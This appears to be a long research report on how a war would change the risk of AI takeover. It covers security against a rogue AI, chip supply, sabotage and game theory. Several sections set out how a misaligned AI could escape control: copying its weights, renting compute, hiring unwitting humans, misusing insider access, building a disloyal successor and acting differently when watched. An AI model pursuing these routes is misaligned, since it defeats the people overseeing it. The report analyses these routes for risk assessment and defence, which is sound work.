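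A rough calculation with invented figures shows why broad access matters more than control of weapons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that armed forces give a takeover-capable AI control of weapons, and an independent 50% chance that they give it broad access to networks and planning. If either is enough real power for a takeover attempt, the chance of at least one is 55%. A complete ban on AI control of weapons would lower it only to 50%, while halving the chance of broad access would lower it to about 33%. In practice the two chances would be linked, since an AI inside military networks might get hold of weapons without permission.

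## Judging whether wartime security would obstruct a rogue AI

An AI with broad access to military networks is less dangerous if somebody notices it misusing that access. War gives governments a reason to guard computers, intercept messages and investigate people who work on secret projects. These measures usually target enemy spies, but they could also obstruct a rogue AI, meaning a misaligned AI acting outside its developer's control. If they do, war would lower f, the chance that the defences fail.

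### What a rogue AI would need

An AI would need a copy of its own model weights to leave its developer's computers. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot. A wartime government could move the most capable models into guarded data centres and limit how fast data can leave. If a model took up two terabytes and the outgoing connection carried one megabyte a second, a full copy would take at least 23 days to transfer, which would give the guards time to notice it.

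The copy would then need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Governments at war often ration scarce goods, so they might make owners register advanced chips and account for the electricity the chips use. These rules would make a hidden cluster of chips harder to keep running. But Chinese companies have smuggled in large numbers of American chips despite export controls, and a register covers only the countries that keep one.

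A rogue AI would need money to rent chips. Wartime governments freeze enemy accounts and make banks report suspicious payments, which could expose an account with no real person behind it. These financial controls are probably a weaker obstacle. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although their country was under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. Investigators traced much of the money but recovered little.

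A rogue AI would also need network access to reach other computers. Defenders can disconnect power grids and weapons from the internet, watch for unusual traffic and repair faulty software. But war also gives armies a reason to connect their systems, since they fight better when those systems can exchange data.

A rogue AI would still need human helpers for some jobs, such as signing a lease or repairing a machine. Background checks on staff keep some unsuitable people away from sensitive work, and intercepting messages may reveal who is taking instructions from outside. But both are mainly meant to find links to a foreign government. Someone doing paid work for what seems to be an ordinary company has no such links and may not know that the employer is an AI.

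### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that most people now use for this problem. Each level is set by the attackers it should stop. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
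| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Standard still under development |

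SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker will spend on one target. The leading state hackers can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, whereas they tailor a top-priority operation, the kind SL5 should stop, to a single organisation. A war could make an AI developer worth that effort, which would leave it more vulnerable to theft than in peacetime even if its security had not changed. Theft by a human government matters for takeover because the government could run a misaligned model without the developer's monitoring.

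Developers do not publish their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk from the AI safety group FAR.AI. Outsiders put them around the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at roughly SL3, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* places most of them at SL2 or SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2, but finds xAI's claim to be safe from a motivated non-state attacker very implausible.

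Even a rating of SL3 may be too generous. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, on the day the company announced the model's limited release. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but under RAND's benchmark for SL3, a developer's suppliers should be as secure as the developer.

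*AI companies are not on track* estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a massive investment, probably with government help. Companies get little commercial return on that spending, but a hostile rival may persuade a government to pay. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint to SL5, partly because of foreign hackers. If the critical period ends before 2030, though, a war that began in 2028 would probably come too late for companies to reach SL5, unless an emergency programme moved much faster than that estimate.

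Better security could also help developers take more care. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that if a rival can immediately steal an AI that speeds up research, the developer can't prioritize safety much without risking its lead. In the race models, a secure lead lets the leader choose a higher safety level.

Some of this improvement would come without a war. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the developers whose policies it studied had promised stronger protection for weights as models became more dangerous. A conflict improves security only if it leads companies to do more than they promised or makes them more likely to keep their promises.

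### An AI that already works inside

Security against spies consists largely of keeping strangers out, but an AI that does its developer's research already has passwords and permission to run programs. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, so changing important software is part of its normal work and would not look suspicious.

RAND's scale covers human insiders only from SL3 up, and some of the measures against them would also work on an AI. For example, software can let a person or a program run a model without being able to copy it. Other measures depend on facts about people that may not hold for an AI. Vetting examines someone's past, but a misaligned AI that behaved perfectly in training would have a clean record. Requiring two employees to approve a sensitive action helps because two people seldom share a secret purpose, but two copies of one model might.

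Developers have an advantage over ordinary spy-catchers because they can record everything an AI does and put it through thousands of tests, which no human employee would accept. That helps only if somebody studies the records and the AI behaves the same way when it knows it is being watched.

An AI inside the company might not need to take anything out. RAND's security levels measure protection against weight theft, and its report doesn't cover tampering with a model or misuse of permitted access. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 builds its disloyal successor as part of its job. A data centre could meet SL5 and still be vulnerable to this.

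For today's models, defences against outsiders and insiders overlap. Alexander Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, including exposed login details. The ordinary security that stops criminals would probably have prevented many of these incidents, but it would do much less against a more capable system that people trusted and had given the access it needed.

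### What the Manhattan Project's security achieved

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a good test of how well wartime security works against insiders. The US Army put the bomb laboratory on a remote plateau at Los Alamos, New Mexico, fenced the site, censored the mail and tried to tell most workers only what they needed to know. Germany learned very little, but the Soviet Union learned a great deal because a few insiders wanted to help it.

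Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and a communist, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team after British security had cleared him. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, joined the laboratory at 18 and approached Soviet intelligence later that year. The two men separately gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

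Vetting and fences did not stop either man, but American codebreakers eventually found evidence against both in wartime Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, more than four years after he had given away the design. Prosecutors never charged Hall, partly because using the telegrams in court would have revealed that the Americans could read them.

A delay of four years could outlast the whole critical period. But a rogue AI would have a harder task than Fuchs in two respects. He had a government waiting to receive his papers, and the AI might have no such recipient. He also needed to carry only a few pages, while a model's weights fill terabytes.

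Knowledge of how to build AI is much closer to what Fuchs stole. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security scale to such knowledge and warns that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Wartime security is therefore more likely to contain a model than to keep its design secret. If the design leaks, a rival may build its own takeover-capable AI sooner, which raises b.

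### The costs of secrecy and automated defence

The outside evaluators who began work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 might be among the first to lose access to the models in a war. A government that classified the leading models would probably admit only testers with security clearances, which few alignment researchers have. Fewer independent people would then look for hidden goals, so d, the chance that the AI is misaligned and people give it real power, would rise. If it planned ahead, the government could avoid much of this by clearing the testers early.

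Security services also have a reason to leave software insecure. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years so that it could spy on Windows users. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many computers still lacked it in May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals and hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide. Such flaws are more valuable in a war, so a government would probably keep more of them secret. Both sides usually run the same software, so a rogue AI that found one of these flaws could use it against either.

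Armed forces and governments may also put AI in charge of the defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that will find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, doubts that automated defence is ready to rely on. A successful break-in shows that an automated attack has worked, but automated defence has no such clear signal, and a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action.

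If enemy attacks came faster than people could respond, commanders would be tempted to let the defending AI act without human approval. The AI could then change settings across the networks that a rogue AI would want to control. If the defending AI were itself misaligned, the army would have given it that control while trying to improve security. This could raise d by more than faster defence lowered f.

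### Whether attacks make the defences better

Companies pay specialists to attack their systems and reveal weaknesses (adversarial testing), and an enemy does this for free. Its attacks improve the defences against a rogue AI if people notice them and repair weaknesses the AI would have used. Defenders can easily learn from clumsy attacks, but they learn nothing from skilled ones until somebody detects them. RAND reports that most long-running intrusions by groups such as state hackers last for years before discovery. Enemy attacks may therefore most improve the defences that a very capable AI would find easiest to beat anyway.

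Project Glasswing shows how a threat can improve software before an enemy strikes. Anthropic started the project on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had similar models. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from the project's first four months, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

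Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%. By 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs, or 12%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs.

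*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public record, 15 of them since early September. It also found that attackers had used just 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which VulnCheck took as a sign that the danger was overstated. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that VulnCheck had counted only the flaws marked as fixed in that record. Anthropic's figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered the report. He also points out that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products. The low number of attacks is also ambiguous, since some flaws may have gone unused because somebody repaired them in time.

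Cornelißen's criticism of VulnCheck is fair, but most of the reported open-source flaws still appear to be unpatched. This is dangerous because other AI systems may find the same flaws before the maintainers fix them. Companies that can repair their own code seem to be better off. Anthropic says customers patched over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of getting a scanning tool built on one of its public models.

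On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using programs, many designed for legitimate security testing, that direct AI agents to break into networks. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

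The agents worked faster and more cheaply than people and searched more thoroughly, but the NCSC did not see them exploit any new kinds of weakness. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and basic good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Organisations had left these weaknesses open for years because human attackers seldom had the patience to find them.

There is little evidence so far that the attacks have improved defences. Software makers were already issuing fixes at record rates by September, when officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received more than a thousand security fixes in October. AI that finds flaws, and fear of attackers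 using it, explain the surge in fixes better than the attacks do. Software is improving, but the NCSC's account suggests that many organisations still neglect basic precautions. This could change, since they have had only about three months to respond.

Neither Glasswing nor most of the autumn's attacks came from a war, so they are evidence about hostile pressure in general. A war might add things they lacked, such as government money for volunteer maintainers or orders to install fixes within days.

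### How much f might change

War could strengthen the defences against an AI's escape and still leave f unchanged, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose half of all takeover attempts require the AI to escape its developer's systems, while the other half use access that people have already given it. If the defences fail against 40% of each kind, f is 40%. A war that halved the failures against escape would lower f to 30%. But if secrecy and automation also raised the failures against trusted AI from 40% to 60%, f would return to 40%.

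The effect of wartime security also depends on how long the conflict lasts. Governments in a long arms race have time to build secure data centres and clear independent testers to work in them, but in a crisis of a few weeks they have time only to restrict access and classify documents. Those measures obstruct the testers at once and may hardly affect an AI that is already inside.

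## Estimating whether war, supply disruption or sabotage would slow frontier AI

A war might delay the development of takeover-capable AI, which would lower b, the chance that somebody builds such AI during the critical period. The main argument for a delay is that very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and most of them are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

### Where AI chips come from

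Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips but don't manufacture them. A factory called a fab prints the circuits on silicon discs (wafers), using machines from a few suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML. Another plant then joins the finished chips to fast memory in a single unit, a step called advanced packaging. Much of that memory comes from South Korea.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, dominates the middle of this chain. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. The Taipei Times (2026) describes a report that traced nearly all the computing power it counted to a single Taiwanese manufacturer. Chips made elsewhere may still depend on Taiwanese suppliers. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 of them, according to the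 Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea, Intel makes some in the United States, and Huawei supplies a small share of the world's AI computing power from China. TSMC's own largest effort abroad is in Arizona, where it plans to invest $265 billion. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, give this timetable:

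| Arizona plant | Progress in 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | Making 4-nanometre chips | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | Equipment due from the fourth quarter | 3-nanometre chips, second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Equipment due in September 2027 | Newer generations, by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation | No date given |
| Fifth fab | Construction began on 4 December | No date given |
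| First packaging plant | Early construction | No date given |

The first fab can make the generation of chips used in many of Nvidia's AI processors, but in August 2025 those chips still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025, *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. The American government wants domestic plants to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term.

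Money can't speed up building and equipping a fab much. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 and, even on an accelerated schedule, expects volume production about two years later. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025), getting a production line working properly can take up to a year after the equipment is in place. So a government that started an emergency fab on the first day of a war would wait several years for its chips.

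### Blockade, invasion and lost inputs

If China interrupted the chip supply, the damage would depend heavily on how it did so. In a quarantine, its coastguard would inspect ships and turn some back. Chips are light and valuable enough to export by air, so a quarantine alone might hardly slow exports.

A full air and sea blockade of Taiwan would stop nearly all exports and cut off the fuel and chemicals that fabs need. Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported liquefied natural gas and can store only a couple of weeks' supply. The fabs might have to shut down, but the blockade would leave them standing, and production could probably restart within months of its end.

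An invasion of Taiwan could destroy its chip fabs. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, predicts that in a shooting war one side would wreck much of Taiwan's manufacturing. Even if China captured a working fab, it would need foreign parts and the cooperation of TSMC's engineers, and the essay argues that the engineers probably wouldn't cooperate much.

Losing a single input is usually milder, because manufacturers can use up stocks, find another supplier or pay more. China's 2025 restrictions on exports of rare earth metals and magnets worried American industry but didn't remove the factories that needed those materials. Chips are harder to replace. A company that switches chip suppliers may have to alter its software and have its products recertified, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026).

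The economic damage could also slow AI by taking away customers and investors. Chatham House cites a Bloomberg forecast that a blockade would reduce global output by 5% and a war between the United States and China would reduce it by nearly 10%.

### Why AI would keep improving without new chips

Chips already in data centres keep running if new ones stop arriving. Developers can move some of these chips from serving customers to research, and researchers can keep finding algorithms that use the same hardware more efficiently.

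Suppose the compute behind frontier AI grows 4-fold a year and better algorithms make each unit of it go 3 times as far. These are close to long-run averages estimated by the research group Epoch AI. Together they amount to 12-fold growth a year. If takeover-capable AI is two years away at that rate, developers need 12 × 12 = 144 times today's effective compute. If the supply of chips then stops and compute no longer grows, algorithms have to provide the whole increase:

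3^t = 144, so t = ln 144 / ln 3 ≈ 4.5 years

The delay is about two and a half years. The same calculation multiplies any remaining time by 2.26, so AI that was six months away would arrive in a little under fourteen months. A war just before takeover-capable AI would therefore delay it much less than a war several years earlier.

A temporary interruption costs less. In this example, growth in compute provides 56% of progress (ln 4 / ln 12), so each month without new chips delays AI by a little over half a month. The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions:

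| Assumption | Time until takeover-capable AI |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 2 years |
| Compute stops growing for 20 months, then resumes its old growth rate | 2.9 years |
| Other fabs keep compute growing 1.5-fold a year | 3.3 years |
| Compute stops growing, but pooling gives the leading project 2.5 times as much | 3.7 years |
| Compute stops growing | 4.5 years |
| Compute stops growing and algorithms improve only 2-fold a year | 7.2 years |

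The last case is quite plausible. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and the 3-fold rate comes from years when they had more chips for experiments each year. AI that does research also needs chips, so with a fixed stock, developers would have to choose between running more automated researchers and running more experiments.

Governments could also speed up frontier AI during a war. Rival companies divide the available chips among themselves in peacetime, but a wartime government could order them to share, or buy chips that now serve customers. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a simulation posted on a forum and based on the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that merging American projects would give the leading one 2.5 times as much compute. That would save about ten months in the example above. Emergency funding could also pay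 for power stations, repairs and more output from the surviving fabs.

METR's November 2026 figure shows how much a delay of this size could matter. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 100-fold in two years, from one day's work to roughly five months' work. If losing new chips slowed this growth as much as in the basic example, the length would double about every eight months and reach about eight days' work in the same period. That is a big difference, but AI would still be improving quickly during the war.

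METR's doubling time was about seven months in early 2025 and has shortened considerably since. If AI-assisted research on algorithms explains much of the change, the 3-fold figure may be out of date. A chip shortage would then delay progress less than the example suggests, unless that research also depends on a growing supply of chips.

### Estimates of recovery time and forecasts

Published estimates of how long the chip industry would take to recover vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for about 15 years. Tom's Hardware reports an expert's warning that a single well-placed missile could delay new iPhones for three years.

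These estimates measure different things. A competitor that matches TSMC's technology after 20 months may still have far too few factories to match its output. If compute stopped growing for 20 months and then resumed its old rate, that would delay AI by about 11 months. An outage of 15 years would outlast the critical period, and the existing stock of chips would eventually shrink as they wore out.

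Little forecasting evidence exists on whether a Taiwan war would delay AI. In late 2025, traders in a small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance that a war would make AI arrive sooner at 18%. The market's creator wanted to compare the loss of chips with the boost from military research. The question can be settled only if a war happens, and even then someone has to guess when AI would have arrived without it. The few traders also have no real money at stake, so they have little reason to study the problem closely.

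According to the forum essay, AI forecasters generally ignore wars that start for reasons unrelated to AI, and discussion of how such a war would affect AI is out of date. Another prediction market cited in the essay gave a 37% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030. The essay's author is not an expert on China and calls the reasoning about the effects of a war mostly speculation. The arithmetic supports expecting a delay better than any of these forecasts do, but we can't use it to estimate how long the fabs would be out of action.

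### What the 2026 Iran war did to the supply chain

The war that began on 28 February 2026 tested how much the chip industry depends on distant suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan in Qatar, which had one of the world's two plants that could make helium pure enough for chipmaking. Chipmakers use helium for jobs such as cooling wafers, and it has no good substitute. The shutdown removed about 30% of the world's supply, which was still missing in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

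Taiwan looked badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korean makers of the memory that AI chips need got 64.7% of their helium from Qatar, according to BISI's *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*.

Yet the industry adapted. By July the United States had become the main supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, even though China had temporarily banned exports, according to customs data analysed in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* cites an estimate by the credit agency Fitch that helium makes up only 0.5% to 1% of production costs, so large chipmakers could afford to outbid other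 buyers.

METR found no slowdown in AI nine months after the war began. New chips take months to reach data centres, so some of the damage could still appear. But the episode suggests losing a third of one cheap input does little to slow AI as long as there are other suppliers and ships can still reach the fabs. A blockade of Taiwan would remove both.

Gas may be a problem for longer. QFC, Qatar's financial centre, reports that missile strikes in March cut the country's capacity to produce liquefied natural gas (LNG) by 17%, potentially for up to five years. Taiwan had been getting about a third of its LNG from Qatar.

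The war also damaged data centres directly. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that this was the first confirmed military attack on a leading cloud company, and that two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) recounts that Gulf states had already spent billions of dollars on becoming a centre for AI.

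The strikes disrupted banks and other businesses, but nothing suggests that they delayed a frontier model. They do weaken the assumption that installed compute would keep running during a war, because a cheap drone can damage a data center, and nobody could replace the damaged chips during a war over Taiwan.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Governments might also slow each other's AI on purpose. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state wouldn't try to build superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

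The threatened responses escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and then to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this arrangement already roughly describes relations between the great powers, because AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they want governments to say clearly what they would respond to and to build data centres away from cities. If the threat worked, it would lower b without anyone carrying it out.

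David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for deterrence. Both sides need to recognise the forbidden step, and the threatened side needs time to act. An intelligence explosion is a poor choice for that step, because it would happen inside a company's computers and might go too far before a rival noticed. Governments would need to forbid an earlier, more visible step.

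In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states can monitor each other's AI projects well enough, or that sabotage would delay those projects for long. Incoming nuclear missiles are fairly easy to recognise, but progress towards superintelligence is not. A developer can limit the damage from sabotage by keeping copies of its work elsewhere and spreading the work over many sites.

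The growth rates used earlier support their second doubt. If an attack destroyed half of a developer's compute and replacement chips kept arriving, it would delay AI by a little over three months. If compute did not grow at all, the delay would be about seven and a half months. To delay AI by years, a rival would have to attack repeatedly or cut off the supply of chips.

That makes Taiwan a possible target for large-scale sabotage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that if Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage in AI, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to prevent that. The temptation would be greatest before fabs in Arizona could replace much of Taiwan's output. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter more than AI in China's decision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, China seems to be planning for an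 AI industry without Taiwanese chips and is considering banning its companies from using foreign fabs.

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025) considers when a government would use force to stop a rival's AI project. The decision depends on how large a shift in power its leaders expect, whether an attack would prevent it, how much harm would follow, and whether they have other options. Leaders would be very unsure of most of these, and between nuclear powers the harm could be enormous. That makes a deliberate attack less likely, but it also makes the threat of attack that MAIM relies on less believable.

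An attack can also lead a project to continue in secret. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. An AI developer that began working in secret after an attack would be harder to inspect and more rushed. Sabotage might then delay the project by a few months while raising d, the chance that the AI is misaligned and people give it real power.

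### What a delay is worth

A delay lowers the risk of takeover only if AI built later would be safer. Suppose d × f, the risk if somebody builds takeover-capable AI in the critical period, is 20%, and r, the risk if nobody does until later, is 10%. If a war lowers b, the chance that somebody builds it in that period, from 60% to 40%, the chance of takeover falls from 16% to 14%. If researchers also use the extra years well and r drops to 5%, the chance of takeover falls to 11%. But if the war raises r to 14%, the chance of takeover is 16.4%, slightly higher than without the war.

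A delay would help safety work only if that work continued during the war. Some of it, such as theory and the study of existing models, needs few new chips, but work that needs large experiments would compete with military projects for a fixed amount of compute. Money would also be short. Insurance Journal (2026) reports an estimate that a war over Taiwan would shrink the American economy by 6.6% and the Chinese economy by 11% in the first year. Companies that had just lost their customers might cut research that brought in no revenue.

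An AI delayed by war would also need less hardware. In the basic example, two years of peace bring 16 times as much compute and algorithms that are 9 times better. In the war case, compute doesn't grow, so algorithms have to become 144 times better to produce the same AI, which then needs only a sixteenth as much compute as in peacetime. More governments and companies could build it, and a rogue copy would more easily find somewhere to run. If the fabs then reopened, developers could combine those algorithms with a sudden supply of new chips, and capabilities might jump faster than in peacetime.

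It is uncertain whether American or Chinese companies would be ahead by then. The simulation based on AI 2027 assumes that losing Taiwan cuts American companies' supply of new chips to between a twelfth and an eighteenth of its former level, while Chinese compute continues to grow. In one run, with an invasion in March 2026 and the theft of an American model, the American lead shrinks to three months. March 2026 has passed without an invasion, and the assumption that Chinese compute would keep growing is generous, since Chinese companies also use Taiwanese chips.

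*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* tentatively argues the opposite. The United States might keep much of its advantage, because it would still have its existing chips, Intel and the Arizona fab, and would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The result depends on which country expands its own production faster. If the United States started with ten times China's compute and its stock stopped growing while China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little over three years.

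A peace settlement could change the balance again. China might demand looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology in return for ending a blockade, and an American government that didn't expect superintelligence might see that as a small concession. The delay would then end with the two rivals close in AI capability and newly hostile, and in the race models developers give up the most safety under those conditions.

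## Testing the claim that a shared AI danger restrains rivals

The common-enemy hypothesis is that a shared danger makes rivals cooperate or hold back. In 1987 President Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly that he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened the Earth. A misaligned AI could be such a threat, since it could take power from Americans and Chinese alike. Rivals who both fear losing control of AI might hold back without becoming friends. If the hypothesis holds for AI, this fear could lower b, the chance that anyone builds takeover-capable AI during the critical period, and d, the chance that such AI is misaligned and people give it real power.

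*Common‐Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews research on the idea that a common enemy leads people to cooperate, where the enemy can be a person, a group or nature. A threat may make each side's contribution more critical, or lead several players to form a coalition against another. People may also favour whoever opposes their enemy. The first explanation fits AI best, because one reckless developer could undo everyone else's precautions.

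But a threat can also discourage cooperation. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) models defenders facing a shared threat. A worse threat makes them cooperate more if each one's effort is useful by itself. If their efforts work well only in combination, and cooperating requires little sacrifice, a worse threat can make them cooperate less. When the threat responds to the defence, a worse threat increases cooperation only if the efforts depend on each other very little. This is discouraging for AI, since a pause by one country achieves little while its rival keeps racing, and a misaligned AI would adapt to whatever people did. *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) also finds that an enemy who attacks the links between allies can either strengthen their network or make it fall apart.

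### The Robbers Cave experiment

The best-known experiment on reconciling hostile groups took place in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif describes how his team brought 22 boys of about 11, none of whom had met before, to a summer camp and split them into two groups. The groups stayed apart until each had its own leaders and rules. The groups, called the Rattlers and the Eagles, then competed in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. Soon they were trading insults, fighting and raiding each other's cabins.

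Bringing the boys together for meals and films didn't help, because they used the occasions to trade more insults. The team then gave them problems that neither group could solve alone. The water ran short, a film they all wanted cost more than either group could afford, and the vehicle that fetched their food broke down. After several such problems the boys got on much better. The share of friends chosen from the other side rose from almost none to 23% in one group and reached 36% in the other. The harshest judgements, such as calling all the other boys "stinkers", fell from 21% of ratings to 1.5% in one group and from 36.5% to 6% in the other.

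In a 1949 experiment, Sherif brought groups together by giving them a common enemy. He left this out of the 1954 Robbers Cave experiment because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts. Instead, he used what he called superordinate goals, which both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. Preventing an AI takeover could be such a goal if each government thought it needed the other's help.

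Critics have since found that the staff did a lot to produce the results. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) recounts that staff inflated scores to increase rivalry and let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the team would otherwise go home. At a camp in 1953, staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. *Necessarily collectivistic* (Platow and Hunter, 2014) points out that the boys at that camp had made friends before Sherif divided them, and that competition did not make them strongly hostile. In a later replication, described in *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments* (Tyerman and Spencer), solidarity within groups fell during the camps, whereas Sherif's theory predicted a rise.

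The experiment is therefore weak evidence that competition alone creates enemies, and better evidence that enemies can cooperate on a shared problem. But the adults had chosen problems that every boy could see and could help with without giving up much. The danger from an AI that behaves well until it can take over is much harder to see, and a country that holds back could lose its lead. The 1953 camp suggests that friendships formed beforehand may help, so contacts between American and Chinese researchers could be worth keeping up even when their governments are on bad terms.

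### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to race for powerful AI or hold back. Each values winning alone at 1, losing at 0.1, mutual restraint at 0.6 and disaster at 0. If either state races, disaster follows with probability p, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

If the rival holds back, racing is worth 1 − p and restraint is worth 0.6, so racing is better only when p is below 0.4. If the rival races, restraint is worth 0.1 × (1 − p), because a state that survives still loses the race. Racing is worth 0.55 × (1 − p), because a state that survives then has an even chance of winning. Racing is therefore the better response to a racing rival for any p below 1, as long as a second racer doesn't add to the danger.

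| What the two states do | Value to this state if p = 20% | Value if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only this state races | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Only the rival races | 0.08 | 0.05 |

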